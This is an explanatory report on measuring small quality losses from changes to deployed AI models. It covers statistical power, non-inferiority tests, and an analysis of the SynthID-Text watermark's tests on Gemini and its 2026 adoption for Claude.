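# Detecting Small Losses of Quality in Deployed AI Models

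## Why small losses matter and why they are hard to see

Companies keep changing large AI models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, after releasing them to the public. Some changes are meant to improve the answers. Others are meant to lower costs, increase safety or make machine-written text recognisable, and may make the answers slightly worse as a side effect. The methods for detecting and measuring these losses come mostly from medical statistics and from the experiments that web companies have long run on their visitors.

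An intervention is a change that a company makes to a model or to the system that serves it. Five kinds are common:

- A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text. A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word and then drawing one. The watermark uses a secret key to influence the draw, so that someone who holds the key can later recognise the result.
- A safety filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classes as dangerous.
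- Activation steering alters the numbers that a model computes internally on the way to each word, in order to push its output towards or away from some trait.
- Quantization stores the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed, at lower precision. This saves memory and computing time.
- A system prompt is the standing text of instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. Changing a sentence of it can change the tone, length or content of the answers.

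A degradation is a loss that an intervention causes, and it can affect either capability or behaviour. Capability is what the model can do. If a quantized model gets a sum wrong that the full-precision model got right, it has lost capability. Behaviour is how the model acts, such as how often it refuses a harmless question about household chemicals. The two kinds of loss require different tests. A set of mathematics problems may show a drop in capability but miss new refusals, because models rarely refuse to do mathematics.

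A small loss of quality matters more the more a model is used. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported that its products reached more than a billion people a week by September 2026 (Friar, 2026, *The Work Now Within Reach*).

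Suppose, for illustration, that a deployed model gives a billion responses a day and that 5% of them fail in some way, such as by stating a wrong fact, including broken code, or refusing needlessly. If an intervention raised the failure rate to 5.1%, one more response in every thousand would fail, adding a million failures a day, or 365 million a year. Most of these would be trivial, perhaps an awkward sentence in an email, but some would be bad advice that a person acted on.

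No single user could notice a loss this small. Someone who asks for 20 answers a day gets 7,300 in a year. About 365 of those would have failed anyway, and the intervention adds seven. The yearly count typically varies by about 19 in either direction by chance, which is enough to hide the extra seven. Only a comparison across very many responses can detect them.

### Live tests and offline tests

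A live A/B test randomly assigns real users to one of two versions. The control group keeps the old version and the treatment group gets the new one; each group is called an "arm" of the test. In the usual set-up, described in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023), both versions run at the same time, each user gets the same version on every visit, and the company compares the averages of the measurements it recorded. *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of a textbook on the subject (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook among the companies that run thousands to tens of thousands of these experiments a year.

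The random split allows a conclusion about cause. Kohavi and Longbotham give an example from Microsoft's Office 365, where users who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users encounter more errors and are also more likely to stay. Comparing a chatbot's ratings in the month before an intervention with those in the month after can mislead in the same way, because the users and their questions will have changed too. When users are randomly assigned and both versions run at the same time, such differences affect both groups alike.

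A live test mostly records what users do, such as whether they give a thumbs-up, ask again, or come back the next day. These are imperfect signs of quality, since a user may well like a wrong answer, and they can even improve when quality falls. Kohavi and Longbotham note that making a search engine worse forces people to issue more queries, so its share of queries rises for a while. A chatbot whose first answers got worse might likewise receive more messages per user.

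In an offline evaluation, the company tests both versions without users by running them on a fixed set of prompts or tasks. It grades the results against an answer key, or has people or another model grade them. This method can show whether an answer was right, it exposes no users to a bad version, and anyone with the same prompts can repeat it. However, it covers only what its designers thought to include, and it usually uses only hundreds or thousands of prompts, which is a severe limit.

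### How small an effect a test can detect

Suppose each response fails with probability p. The variance of a single outcome, σ², is then p(1−p), which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 at a failure rate of 5%. If each arm has n responses, the difference between the two observed failure rates has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling alone. With 10,000 responses per arm, it is 0.31 percentage points, so two identical versions would often differ by about 0.3 points by chance, three times the loss in the illustration.

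Analysts use significance tests to avoid mistaking luck for a real effect. They usually call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because two identical versions would differ by that much, in either direction, only 5% of the time. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect, so the same threshold corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

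This convention controls false alarms. It does nothing to limit misses. For that one needs the power of the test, which is the probability that it flags a real effect of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the test would flag with a stated power, usually 80%. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give the standard rule that connects it with the number of observations:

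n ≈ 16σ²/Δ² = 16·p(1−p)/Δ²

Here n is the number of responses in each arm and Δ is the minimum detectable effect.

The 16 comes from requiring that 80% of tests detect a true difference of Δ. To count as significant, an observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. Observed differences follow a bell curve centred on Δ, and 80% of them lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below Δ. So for 80% of tests to reach significance, Δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The standard error is σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/Δ². The factor 2 × 2.8² is 15.7, which Kohavi and colleagues round up to 16.

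In the illustration, p = 0.05 and Δ = 0.001, so the rule gives n = 16 × 0.0475 / 0.000001, or 760,000 responses per arm. Halving the effect quadruples n because Δ is squared, so detecting a loss of 0.05 percentage points takes about 3 million responses per arm. The same formulas can be used to work out what losses tests of other sizes could detect at a failure rate of 5%.

| Responses per arm | Standard error of the difference (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Chance of flagging a rise from 5% to 5.1% |
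|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 2.7 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 0.097 | 0.27 | 18% |
| 760,000 | 0.035 | 0.10 | 81% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0097 | 0.027 | over 99% |

Many offline evaluations use about 1,000 prompts, as in the top row. At that size, the chance of flagging the loss is barely higher than the 5% false alarm rate, so the result is almost no evidence of whether a loss this small has occurred. Comparing both versions item by item on the same prompts helps, but seldom enough to make up for a sample several hundred times too small.

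A company that serves a billion responses a day produces 1.5 million in a little over two minutes, but the rule counts only responses whose outcome is known. If one user in a thousand left a rating, for example, collecting 760,000 rated responses per arm would take 760 million responses per arm. Grading that many answers by hand is not feasible, and grading them with another model adds that model's own mistakes. The figure is also a minimum, because it treats every response as independent. In a live test, the company usually assigns users rather than individual responses to each arm, and one user's responses resemble each other. Kohavi and Longbotham point out that the analyst must then compute the standard error by other methods, and it will usually be larger.

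Low power also makes a test's alarms less reliable. Suppose that one intervention in ten truly makes answers worse. By the formula in Kohavi and colleagues' 2022 paper, 22% of the significant losses would be false alarms if every test had 80% power, and 53% if every test had 20%. In a weak test, only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance, so a real loss that is detected looks bigger than it is. An engineer therefore has reason to dismiss a bad result from a small test, but will probably make the mistake of accepting a good result from the same test.

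Web companies also have trouble detecting small effects. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, report that changes to websites typically move a metric by less than 1% of its value. They re-examined a published claim, based on 919 visits, that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%. They repeated the experiment on three sites with more than 7.1 million users altogether and got a pooled increase of 0.21% (p = 0.08), so even with that many users they could not tell whether the effect was real. If the true increase was 0.21%, the largest of the three tests had a 39% chance of detecting it, and the other two had 7% and 6%.

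In that largest test, on the website of the SeaWorld theme park in Orlando, 47.13% of users clicked when the buttons were square and 47.21% when they were round. Although each arm had 1.4 million users, the gap of 0.08 percentage points was well within the range of chance. This is partly because the click rate was close to 50%, where the variance, p(1−p), is greatest. By the rule, detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points from a base of 47% takes about 4 million users per arm, five times as many as from a base of 5%.

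An experiment can detect smaller effects with the same traffic if the analyst removes variation unrelated to the intervention. *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) introduced a method for this called CUPED. The analyst subtracts from each user's result the part that the user's earlier activity would have predicted. Because users are assigned to versions at random, the correction favours neither version. If the correlation between earlier and later activity is ρ, the correction multiplies the variance by 1−ρ². On Microsoft's search engine Bing, it cut variance by about half, so an experiment needed only about half as many users for the same power. The major experimentation platforms have since adopted and extended CUPED (Deng, Xifara and colleagues, 2023). It helps most with measures of steady habits,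 such as how often a person visits, and less with rare failures that earlier activity hardly predicts.

Repeated checking makes a test less reliable. An analyst who looks at the results every day and stops as soon as the difference is statistically significant has many chances to mistake random variation for a real difference. Checking ten times at even intervals raises the rate of false alarms for two identical versions from 5% to about 19%. Kohavi and Longbotham warn that such peeking requires a correction, and some platforms compute "always-valid" p-values that account for it. A company that hopes to find no harm may instead be tempted to stop early, before it has enough data to detect any.

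### When the loss falls on a few users

So far the loss has been spread evenly across users, but often it will not be. If a loss d affects only a share f of the traffic, the average falls by only f·d, which is called dilution. Suppose an intervention raises the failure rate of 1% of users by 10 points, from 5% to 15%, and leaves the other 99% unaffected. The average failure rate rises by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points, the same as when the loss was spread evenly, so the two cases look the same in the overall figures.

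They are very different for the people concerned. Someone in the affected group who asks for 20 answers a day now gets three bad ones instead of one. If the service has a billion users, that group contains 10 million people.

This kind of loss is also far easier to detect if one knows which group to check. Inside the affected group, Δ is 0.10 and the failure rate midway between the old and the new is 10%, so the rule gives 16 × 0.09 / 0.01, or about 150 responses per arm instead of 760,000. Only one response in a hundred comes from the group, so finding those 150 would still take about 15,000 responses per arm.

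Experimenters use the term "triggering" for analysing only the users whom a change could have affected. Kohavi and Longbotham give the example of a new checkout page, which affects only the 10% of visitors who start to check out. The other 90% only add noise. For a fair comparison, the analyst must also record which users in the control arm would have encountered the change. This is fairly simple in principle for a safety filter. The analyst runs the filter silently on the control traffic as well, logs when it would have stepped in, and compares only the conversations where it stepped in or would have done so.

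A watermark or a quantized model affects every response, so there is no trigger to log. The harm may still be concentrated in one language, one type of task or very long conversations, and the analyst must guess which. Kohavi and Longbotham mention a change to a website's code that worked on most browsers but failed on an old version of Internet Explorer. An analyst who had not split the results by browser would have seen at most a slight dip.

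Splitting the results into many groups produces false positives. With 100 groups and the usual 5% threshold, about five will show a significant difference by chance. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by 100. By the same derivation as before, that raises the requirement from about 150 responses per arm in each group to about 340, which is still very few. So there are usually enough responses to detect a concentrated loss. The hard part is including the right group in the analysis. If nobody has thought of a group, or it cannot be identified from the logs, its loss stays hidden in the average.

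### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

Medical statisticians have warned for decades against reporting a non-significant result as evidence that an intervention had no effect. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, noted that a significant result in a large study may be clinically unimportant, but considered the misreading of non-significant results a far greater problem. As the table above shows, a test with 10,000 responses per arm will miss a rise from 5% to 5.1% about 94 times in 100, and each time an analyst could truthfully write "no significant difference".

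A confidence interval makes the weakness visible. It runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above, and such intervals contain the true value in 95% of tests. Suppose two tests each find a failure rate of 5.00% for the old version and 5.02% for the new one. The first test had 10,000 responses per version, and its interval for the increase in failure rate runs from −0.58 to +0.62 percentage points. The second had 5 million per version, and its interval runs from −0.01 to +0.05. Neither difference is statistically significant, but at a billion responses a day the first result is compatible with 6 million extra failures daily, and the second with at most half a million.

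People usually want to know whether the loss is small enough to accept, and a non-inferiority test addresses that directly. Medical researchers use it to check that a new treatment, perhaps a cheaper one, is not appreciably worse than the established one. Before the test, the company sets a margin, which is the largest loss it will tolerate. It then runs the test and computes the confidence interval for the loss. It may conclude that the loss is acceptably small only if the whole interval lies below the margin. With a margin of 0.1 points, the test with 5 million responses meets this condition, but the test with 10,000 does not.

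A non-inferiority test requires the company to show that any loss is smaller than the margin. A company that collects little data will probably find no significant difference in an ordinary test, and can present that as good news, but it will fail a non-inferiority test because its interval will be too wide. The two tests can also disagree when there is plenty of data. With 50 million responses per arm, the same rise from 5.00% to 5.02% would be clearly significant, with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points, but it would still comfortably pass the non-inferiority test.

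The same sample-size rule applies, with the margin in place of Δ. If the intervention does no harm, 760,000 responses per arm give an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 0.1 points. If it causes a loss of 0.05 points, half the margin, the company needs four times as many responses to show that the loss is within the margin.

Enough data can therefore support a claim that an effect is negligible. Martin Burton, writing for Cochrane UK, part of a network that reviews medical evidence, says that reviewers with a large body of evidence sometimes conclude that any effect is trivially small and that further studies are unnecessary. Kohavi and colleagues reasoned similarly about the button study. They calculated how large an effect would have given the original experiment even a one-in-three chance of detecting it, then showed that the effect in their own, much larger tests was significantly smaller.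 This put an upper limit on the effect of rounded corners, though it did not prove that there was none.

Statistics cannot determine what margin to accept. Accepting 0.1 points means accepting up to a million extra failures a day in the illustration, and whether a watermark or a safety filter is worth that depends on what it achieves and how bad the failures are. A company also has to set the margin before it sees the interval, because afterward it could choose a margin that the interval happens to clear. Small losses can also add up over successive changes. If a company makes ten interventions in a row and tests each only against the version just before it, each could lose slightly less than 0.1 points and pass, yet together they could lower quality by almost a full point. To catch that, the company would have to keep an old version running and test against it from time to time.

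## A watermark tested on 20 million Gemini responses

Google puts a watermark named SynthID-Text into the text that its chatbot Gemini writes. Before adopting it, the company ran a live A/B test on about 20 million responses to see whether users liked the watermarked answers less, and found no significant difference. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and the test, and gives a mathematical reason to expect no difference. The live test was much less sensitive than its size suggests, because it counted only the responses that users rated.

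### How the watermark chooses a word

SynthID-Text leaves the model alone and changes only how the software that runs it draws each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the model's probabilities:

1. The software feeds a secret key and the last four tokens into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. This number is the seed.
2. From the seed, the software computes a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the model's vocabulary, with equal chances of either. It does this afresh for each round of a tournament.
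3. It draws the contestants from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can enter many times. A tournament of three rounds needs eight contestants.
4. The contestants meet in random pairs. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
5. The last contestant left becomes the next token of the answer.

Someone who has the key can recompute the scores of any text. The scores average about 0.5 in ordinary text and higher in watermarked text, because tokens with high scores tended to win their matches. The difference is easier to detect in longer texts. Detection also depends on the model having more than one likely token to choose from. If one token has a probability of 99%, nearly every match pairs that token with itself, so the tournament has almost no effect on which token is chosen or on the average score.

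### Why the average stays the same

Suppose the next word will be either "big", with probability 0.7, or "large", with probability 0.3, and the tournament consists of a single match. Both contestants are "big" with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and both are "large" with probability 0.3² = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases there is one of each, and only then do the scores matter. The seed can give the two words four combinations of scores, all equally likely:

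| Score of "big" | Score of "large" | Probability of writing "big" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.49 + 0.42 × ½ = 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.49 + 0.42 × ½ = 0.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.49 + 0.42 = 0.91 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.49 |

The last column averages 0.70, exactly the probability that the model gave to "big". Each word wins half of the mixed matches in the long run, so neither becomes more likely.

The same argument works for a vocabulary of any size. Let p(x) be the model's probability for token x, g(x) the token's score, and G the total probability of all tokens that score 1. After one match, the probability of x is

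p′(x) = p(x) · (1 + g(x) − G)

g(x) and G both average ½ over seeds, so they cancel and leave p(x). The next round starts from p′ and uses new scores, so it preserves the average too. Google's experiments generally used 30 rounds. Running that tournament directly would take about a billion contestants per token, but software can instead apply the formula 30 times and draw one token at the end. The paper's supplement proves the result for any number of rounds, and *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) reproduces the theorem.

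The proof requires exactly two contestants per match. With three, "big" would win 97.3% of the time when it alone scored 1, and 34.3% of the time when only "large" scored 1. Its average over the four combinations of scores would be 67.9%, so "large", the rarer word, would gain about two percentage points. Gemini uses the two-contestant version, a distribution-preserving watermark that Dathathri and colleagues call "non-distortionary". They also offer a "distortionary" version with more contestants, which is easier to detect but reduces quality somewhat.

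### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds on average over seeds, but an individual seed can still change the probabilities, and the watermark is detectable only because of these changes. In the example, half of the seeds move the probability of "big" to 91% or 49%.

To extend the guarantee from one token to a whole response, the software must use each seed only once in that response. If the same four tokens recur, they produce the same seed and the same shift, which can trap the model in a repeating loop. SynthID-Text therefore keeps a list of the four-token sequences it has already used in the response, and draws the next token without the watermark whenever one recurs. The probability of any complete response, averaged over keys, is then the same with the watermark as without it, so any measure that grades one response at a time, such as a user's rating or an exam mark, has the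 same expected value.

The watermark does reduce variety across responses. When two answers to the same question reach the same four tokens, they get the same seed. Without the watermark, both would continue with the same word in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases in the example. With one match, this rises to 62% on average over seeds, and further rounds raise it more. Someone who asked for a shop name in ten separate chats would therefore see more repeats, though no single suggestion would be worse on average.

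Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their version reduces variety somewhat. With an older method, Gumbel sampling, the same prompt always gets the same answer, because the key and the preceding tokens determine the next token. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a watermark from Meta, restores some variety by switching at random between two keys.

*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that no watermark can preserve the distribution across many responses if its seeds repeat. SynthID-Text can also skip sequences that appeared in earlier responses, but then it leaves more text unmarked. A company cannot use a new key for every response either, because the detector would have to try every key. By the paper's formula, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% per key would wrongly flag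 63% of unmarked texts if it tried 100 keys.

A company may therefore keep one key for a long time, whereas the proof averages over all possible keys. Each four-token sequence gets its own seed, so the shifts should largely cancel across varied text, but not within a phrase that recurs in many answers. If the key happens to make the wrong word more likely after a common medical phrase, it does so every time that phrase appears.

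Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, looked for such damage in answers to medical exam questions. They tested DipMark, another distribution-preserving watermark, with one fixed key and found that it significantly increased the share of answers in which the model Phi-4-14B chose the right option but made an error in its explanation. They tested many combinations of model and watermark, so a single significant result could be due to chance, but the proof does not rule out this kind of loss.

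### The live experiment

Google sent a random fraction of Gemini's queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Users could press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under each response. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that the difference in quality and usefulness, as people judged it, was negligible, and Google went on to watermark Gemini's responses.

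The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates are both fractions of the ratings received, so they add up to 100% in each arm. When one rises, the other falls by the same amount, so the paper reports a single measurement in two forms. The two differences should therefore be equal in percentage points. The reported figures may differ because of rounding, or because they are relative changes, which would fit a thumbs-up share of about two-thirds. In either case, the difference is about 0.01 percentage points in the watermark's favour.

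The thumbs-up share of ratings does not measure how often users rate. If the watermark had made answers duller, and users had given 10% fewer thumbs-up and 10% fewer thumbs-down ratings as a result, the share would have stayed the same. Dividing each count by the number of responses would have shown the drop.

The experiment split queries rather than users, so one person could receive both watermarked and unmarked answers. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because a person who rates many responses affects both arms about equally. However, it hides effects that build up over time, such as people losing interest in Gemini. It is also poorly suited to detecting a loss of variety, because each rating covers one response and a user who asks again may get the other version.

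The proof already implies no average loss in single responses, so the experiment mainly checked what the proof doesn't cover, which is the particular key, software faults, and speed. Large services often have a small model draft the next few tokens and the large model accept or reject them, and Dathathri and colleagues had to devise new algorithms to combine this with a watermark. A mistake in those algorithms could make answers much worse. The watermark slows generation only slightly. On Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, the 30-round tournament added 0.57% to the time per token, or about 44 milliseconds for an answer of 500 tokens.

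### What the live test could have detected

The precision of the result depends on the number of ratings, which the main text of the paper does not give. Suppose users rated 1% of the responses and 70% of the ratings were positive. Each arm had about 10 million responses, so it would have had about 100,000 ratings. The variance of one rating would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the standard error of the difference between the arms would be √(2 × 0.21 / 100,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would then extend about 0.4 points either side of the estimate, and the minimum detectable effect at 80% power would be about 0.6 points.

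The 1% is an assumption and may be too high. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns in their conversations, or 0.6%. The public may rate more or less often, so the table covers a wide range of rates.

| Share of responses rated | Ratings per arm | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
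|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.65 | ±1.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.6% | 60,000 | 0.26 | ±0.52 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.20 | ±0.40 | 0.57 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 0.09 | ±0.18 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 0.02 | ±0.04 | 0.06 |

The assumed share of positive ratings matters much less. If 50% of the ratings were positive instead of 70%, the standard error in the 1% row would rise only from 0.20 to 0.22 points.

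The observed difference was only 0.01 points, but an imprecise test can also produce a difference that small by chance. If users rated 1% of responses, the interval for the change in the thumbs-up share runs from about −0.39 to +0.41 points. This rules out a fall from 70% to 69%, and the larger fall that a serious software fault would cause, but not a fall from 70% to 69.7%. At a billion responses a day, a fall to 69.7% would mean 3 million more responses a day that users would have marked down instead of up, if unrated responses followed the same pattern as rated ones.

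The hypothetical intervention in the previous section raised the failure rate from 5% to 5.1%. If users rated good and bad answers equally often, this would lower the thumbs-up share by at most 0.1 points. A test with 100,000 ratings per arm would have about an 8% chance of detecting a 0.1-point drop. An 80% chance would require about 3.4 million ratings per arm, or 340 million responses per arm if users rated 1% of them.

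The people who rate answers may not be typical, which could make a loss of quality easier or harder to detect. Suppose that users were five times as likely to rate an answer if it was a failure, and always gave failures a thumbs-down. Failures would then supply about 21% of the ratings, and the same intervention would lower the thumbs-up share by about 0.3 percentage points. The chance of detecting it would rise to about one in three. If users did not recognise the failures, the chance would be no higher than the false alarm rate. *Working with AI* (2025), an analysis of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, relies mainly on other measures of success because of concern about this kind of selection.

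A considerably larger loss in one kind of task could have escaped notice. If 5% of the rated answers contained code, an 8-point fall in the thumbs-up share for code would have lowered the overall share by only 0.4 points. Google could easily have checked code separately. With 5,000 code ratings per arm, it could have detected a fall of about 2.6 points. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that Google reported only aggregate results and that nobody outside the company could validate the experiment.

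### The side-by-side test and automatic checks

Google also ran a smaller test, for which it published the answers and ratings. Gemma 7B-IT, a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, answered 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of English questions that call for an explanation of several sentences. It answered each question once with the watermark and once without. Raters compared the two answers on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. Dathathri and colleagues found no significant preference on any of the five, whether or not they counted ties.

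Direct comparison is more sensitive than a thumbs-up button, because both answers respond to the same question and every pair yields a judgement. But 3,000 pairs is still a small sample. The loss can be measured as the share of pairs in which the unmarked answer wins minus the share in which the watermarked one wins. With one judgement per pair and no ties, the standard error of that gap would be 1/√3,000, or 1.8 points, and the minimum detectable effect would be 5.1 points, which means the unmarked answers would have to win about 52.6% of the pairs. If half of the pairs were ties, the minimum detectable effect would be 3.6 points, for instance 26.8% wins against 23.2%.

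The test could therefore reliably detect a watermark that made, on balance, one answer in 20 or 30 visibly worse. One extra failure per thousand answers would have affected about three of the 3,000 questions. Sander and colleagues collected twice as many human comparisons for TextSeal, 6,000 in five languages, and found no perceptible difference in quality. But doubling the number of pairs lowers the minimum detectable effect only from 5.1 to 3.6 points, assuming no ties.

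The results also apply most directly to the model and questions that Google used. ELI5 contains prose that a model can continue in many acceptable ways. A model has fewer acceptable options when it writes programs or calculations, so the watermark affects its choice of token less often, but a single wrong token can ruin the result.

Dathathri and colleagues also found no significant difference between watermarked and unmarked text in perplexity or in scores on standard benchmarks. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. It rises when a watermark pushes a model towards unlikely words, but a fluent false statement can have low perplexity. Benchmarks do test whether answers are correct, though their size limits how small a loss they can detect.

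Even a benchmark with an answer key can miss errors in the text around the answer. When Rieff and colleagues applied the distortionary version of SynthID-Text to Phi-4-14B, its accuracy on the medical questions fell by only 3.2 points. However, the share of responses that gave the right option but contained at least one error rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. Some watermarked responses named drugs that do not exist. Gemini does not use this version, so these figures do not estimate any loss of quality in Gemini.

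### An independent test of the same method

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text, in its distribution-preserving form, on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They set in advance the largest difference they would accept as equivalent, much as in a non-inferiority test. They also compared two unwatermarked runs with different random draws to see how much answers vary by chance.

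The watermark passed both tests on 500 open-ended questions. Average perplexity changed by 0.3% on both Gemma and Llama, well within the 5% limit. Another language model compared the answers without knowing which were watermarked, and it preferred the watermarked ones 50.1% of the time on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama, counting ties as half. The allowed range was 45% to 55%, so the comparison could show only that any loss was no more than moderate.

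They also had each model write ten programs for each of 364 problems, and tested the programs. On Gemma, 61.8% of the programs passed with the watermark and 61.4% without it. On Llama, 60.7% passed with the watermark and 63.8% without it. This loss of 3.1 points was statistically significant, and its confidence interval extended just beyond the limit of 5 points, so the watermark failed the equivalence test on Llama. Changing only the random draw produced no comparable difference. But between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

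A loss of this size is hard to reconcile with a proof that the average does not change. It could be due to chance, or to the key if all the watermarked runs shared one. A given key will improve results on some problems and worsen them on others, and 364 problems may be too few for these effects to cancel. Writing ten programs per problem reduces this variation less than it might seem, because programs that begin alike get the same seeds and so the same shifts. Comparing two unmarked runs cannot reveal the variation, since neither uses a key. Repeating the experiment with many different keys would reveal it, and the losses and gains should average out to zero if the proof applies and the software is correct. But for users of a service that keeps a single key, the loss under that key matters more than the average across keys.

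## Claude's watermark and the dispute over changed behaviour

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. It cited Google's Gemini experiment as evidence that quality would not suffer. Many users, especially programmers, were unconvinced, and Nemecek and colleagues note press reports of cancelled subscriptions. These users mostly feared a loss of capability, such as broken code. There is some evidence that watermarks can change behaviour, including how often a model refuses harmless requests, but it comes from watermarks other than Claude's.

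### What Anthropic announced

News of Claude's watermark came out through a help page on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gave a fuller account on 14 August. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can recognise it. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region.

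Anthropic states that the watermark has no practical impact on the quality or content of Claude's answers. It reports seeing no impact on content, creativity or readability in internal testing, and also cites Google's live test on Gemini and the side-by-side comparison by human raters. Anthropic published no figures from its own tests, so nobody outside the company can work out how small a loss those tests could have detected. It also did not mention the share of programs that run correctly or the rate of refusals.

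Anthropic argues that the watermark has few choices to influence in code, because often only one token will work. That is true of a closing bracket, but writing code also involves open choices, such as which library to use or which case to handle first, and the watermark has its full effect on those. Anthropic adds that the watermark "isn't applied" where an exact output is required. This could mean that the software switches the watermark off when one token is nearly certain, or just that the watermark makes no difference there. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no company discloses whether it uses such a cutoff.

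The watermark now covers almost all Claude models, including older ones. The table follows the list in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* as of early December 2026.

| Claude models | Text watermark |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Yes |
| Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5 and 5.5; Haiku 5.5 | Yes |
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6; Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6; Haiku 4.5 | Yes, but not reliably with non-default sampling settings |
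| Opus 3 | The same, on Anthropic's own services only |

The watermark applies in the programming tool Claude Code and, except for Opus 3, when customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Users cannot turn it off, so they cannot simply compare answers with and without it. The exception for older models may make such a comparison possible. The sampling settings are temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and top_p and top_k, which exclude unlikely ones. A researcher could set top_k so high that it excludes almost nothing, which would barely change the probabilities but might remove the watermark. The researcher could then compare answers with and without that setting on the same day. Someone with access to Anthropic's detector, which is in private preview, would have to confirm that the watermark was gone.

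Comparing answers over time would be less reliable, because Anthropic may have changed other things between the two sets of answers. In mid-November, Anthropic still listed Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as having no text watermark, so anyone who saved these models' earlier answers could repeat the questions now.

### What carries over from Gemini

The proof that SynthID-Text preserves the average applies to any model, including Claude, because it concerns how tokens are drawn. It requires two contestants per match and seeds that do not recur within a response. Anthropic writes that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness, which is consistent with the two-contestant version, but Anthropic has not published the settings.

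The watermark's effect on quality depends heavily on settings such as the number of contestants. Rieff and colleagues ran SynthID-Text on UltraMedical-70B, an open medical model that answered 86.6% of exam questions correctly without a watermark. It scored 87.0% with two contestants and 63.1% with six. A company legally required to make its text detectable has some reason to prefer more contestants, because at a false alarm rate of 1%, the watermark was detectable in 99% of that model's answers with six contestants but only 67% with two.

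Google's live test applies much less to Claude. It tested Google's key and software, and Anthropic has its own. It also measured whether people liked chat answers, whereas much of Claude's work is code and long agent tasks, in which the model runs commands and acts on the results. Thumbs-up ratings are a poor measure of such work because a program can look fine and fail a week later.

Agent tasks also involve many responses, and the proof covers one response at a time. Programmers often have a model attempt the same problem several times and keep a version that passes their tests. Suppose success depends on a single choice between two tokens, which the model gets right 30% of the time. Without a watermark, at least one of two attempts is right in 1 − 0.7² = 51% of cases. If both attempts reach the choice after the same four tokens, they share a seed, and with 30 rounds they choose the same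 token about 98% of the time, instead of 58%. At least one is then right in only 31% of cases. Each attempt still succeeds 30% of the time, so a test that scores single attempts would not detect the loss.

This is an extreme case, since real attempts can diverge in many places. The loss disappears if the service uses a different key for each attempt or skips sequences it used in earlier attempts. Anthropic has not said publicly whether it does either.

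### Newer tests on code and reasoning

The coding test by Nemecek and colleagues, which found a loss of 3.1 points on Llama and none on Gemma, is the closest available substitute for a test of Claude. Their detector could barely identify the watermark in the same programs, scoring 0.55 on one model and 0.57 on the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But about 70% of the programs differed from their unmarked counterparts, so a watermark that is hard to detect can still change the code. The researchers generated ten programs per problem but reported only the average success rate. Counting the problems with at least one working program would show whether repeated attempts had become less useful.

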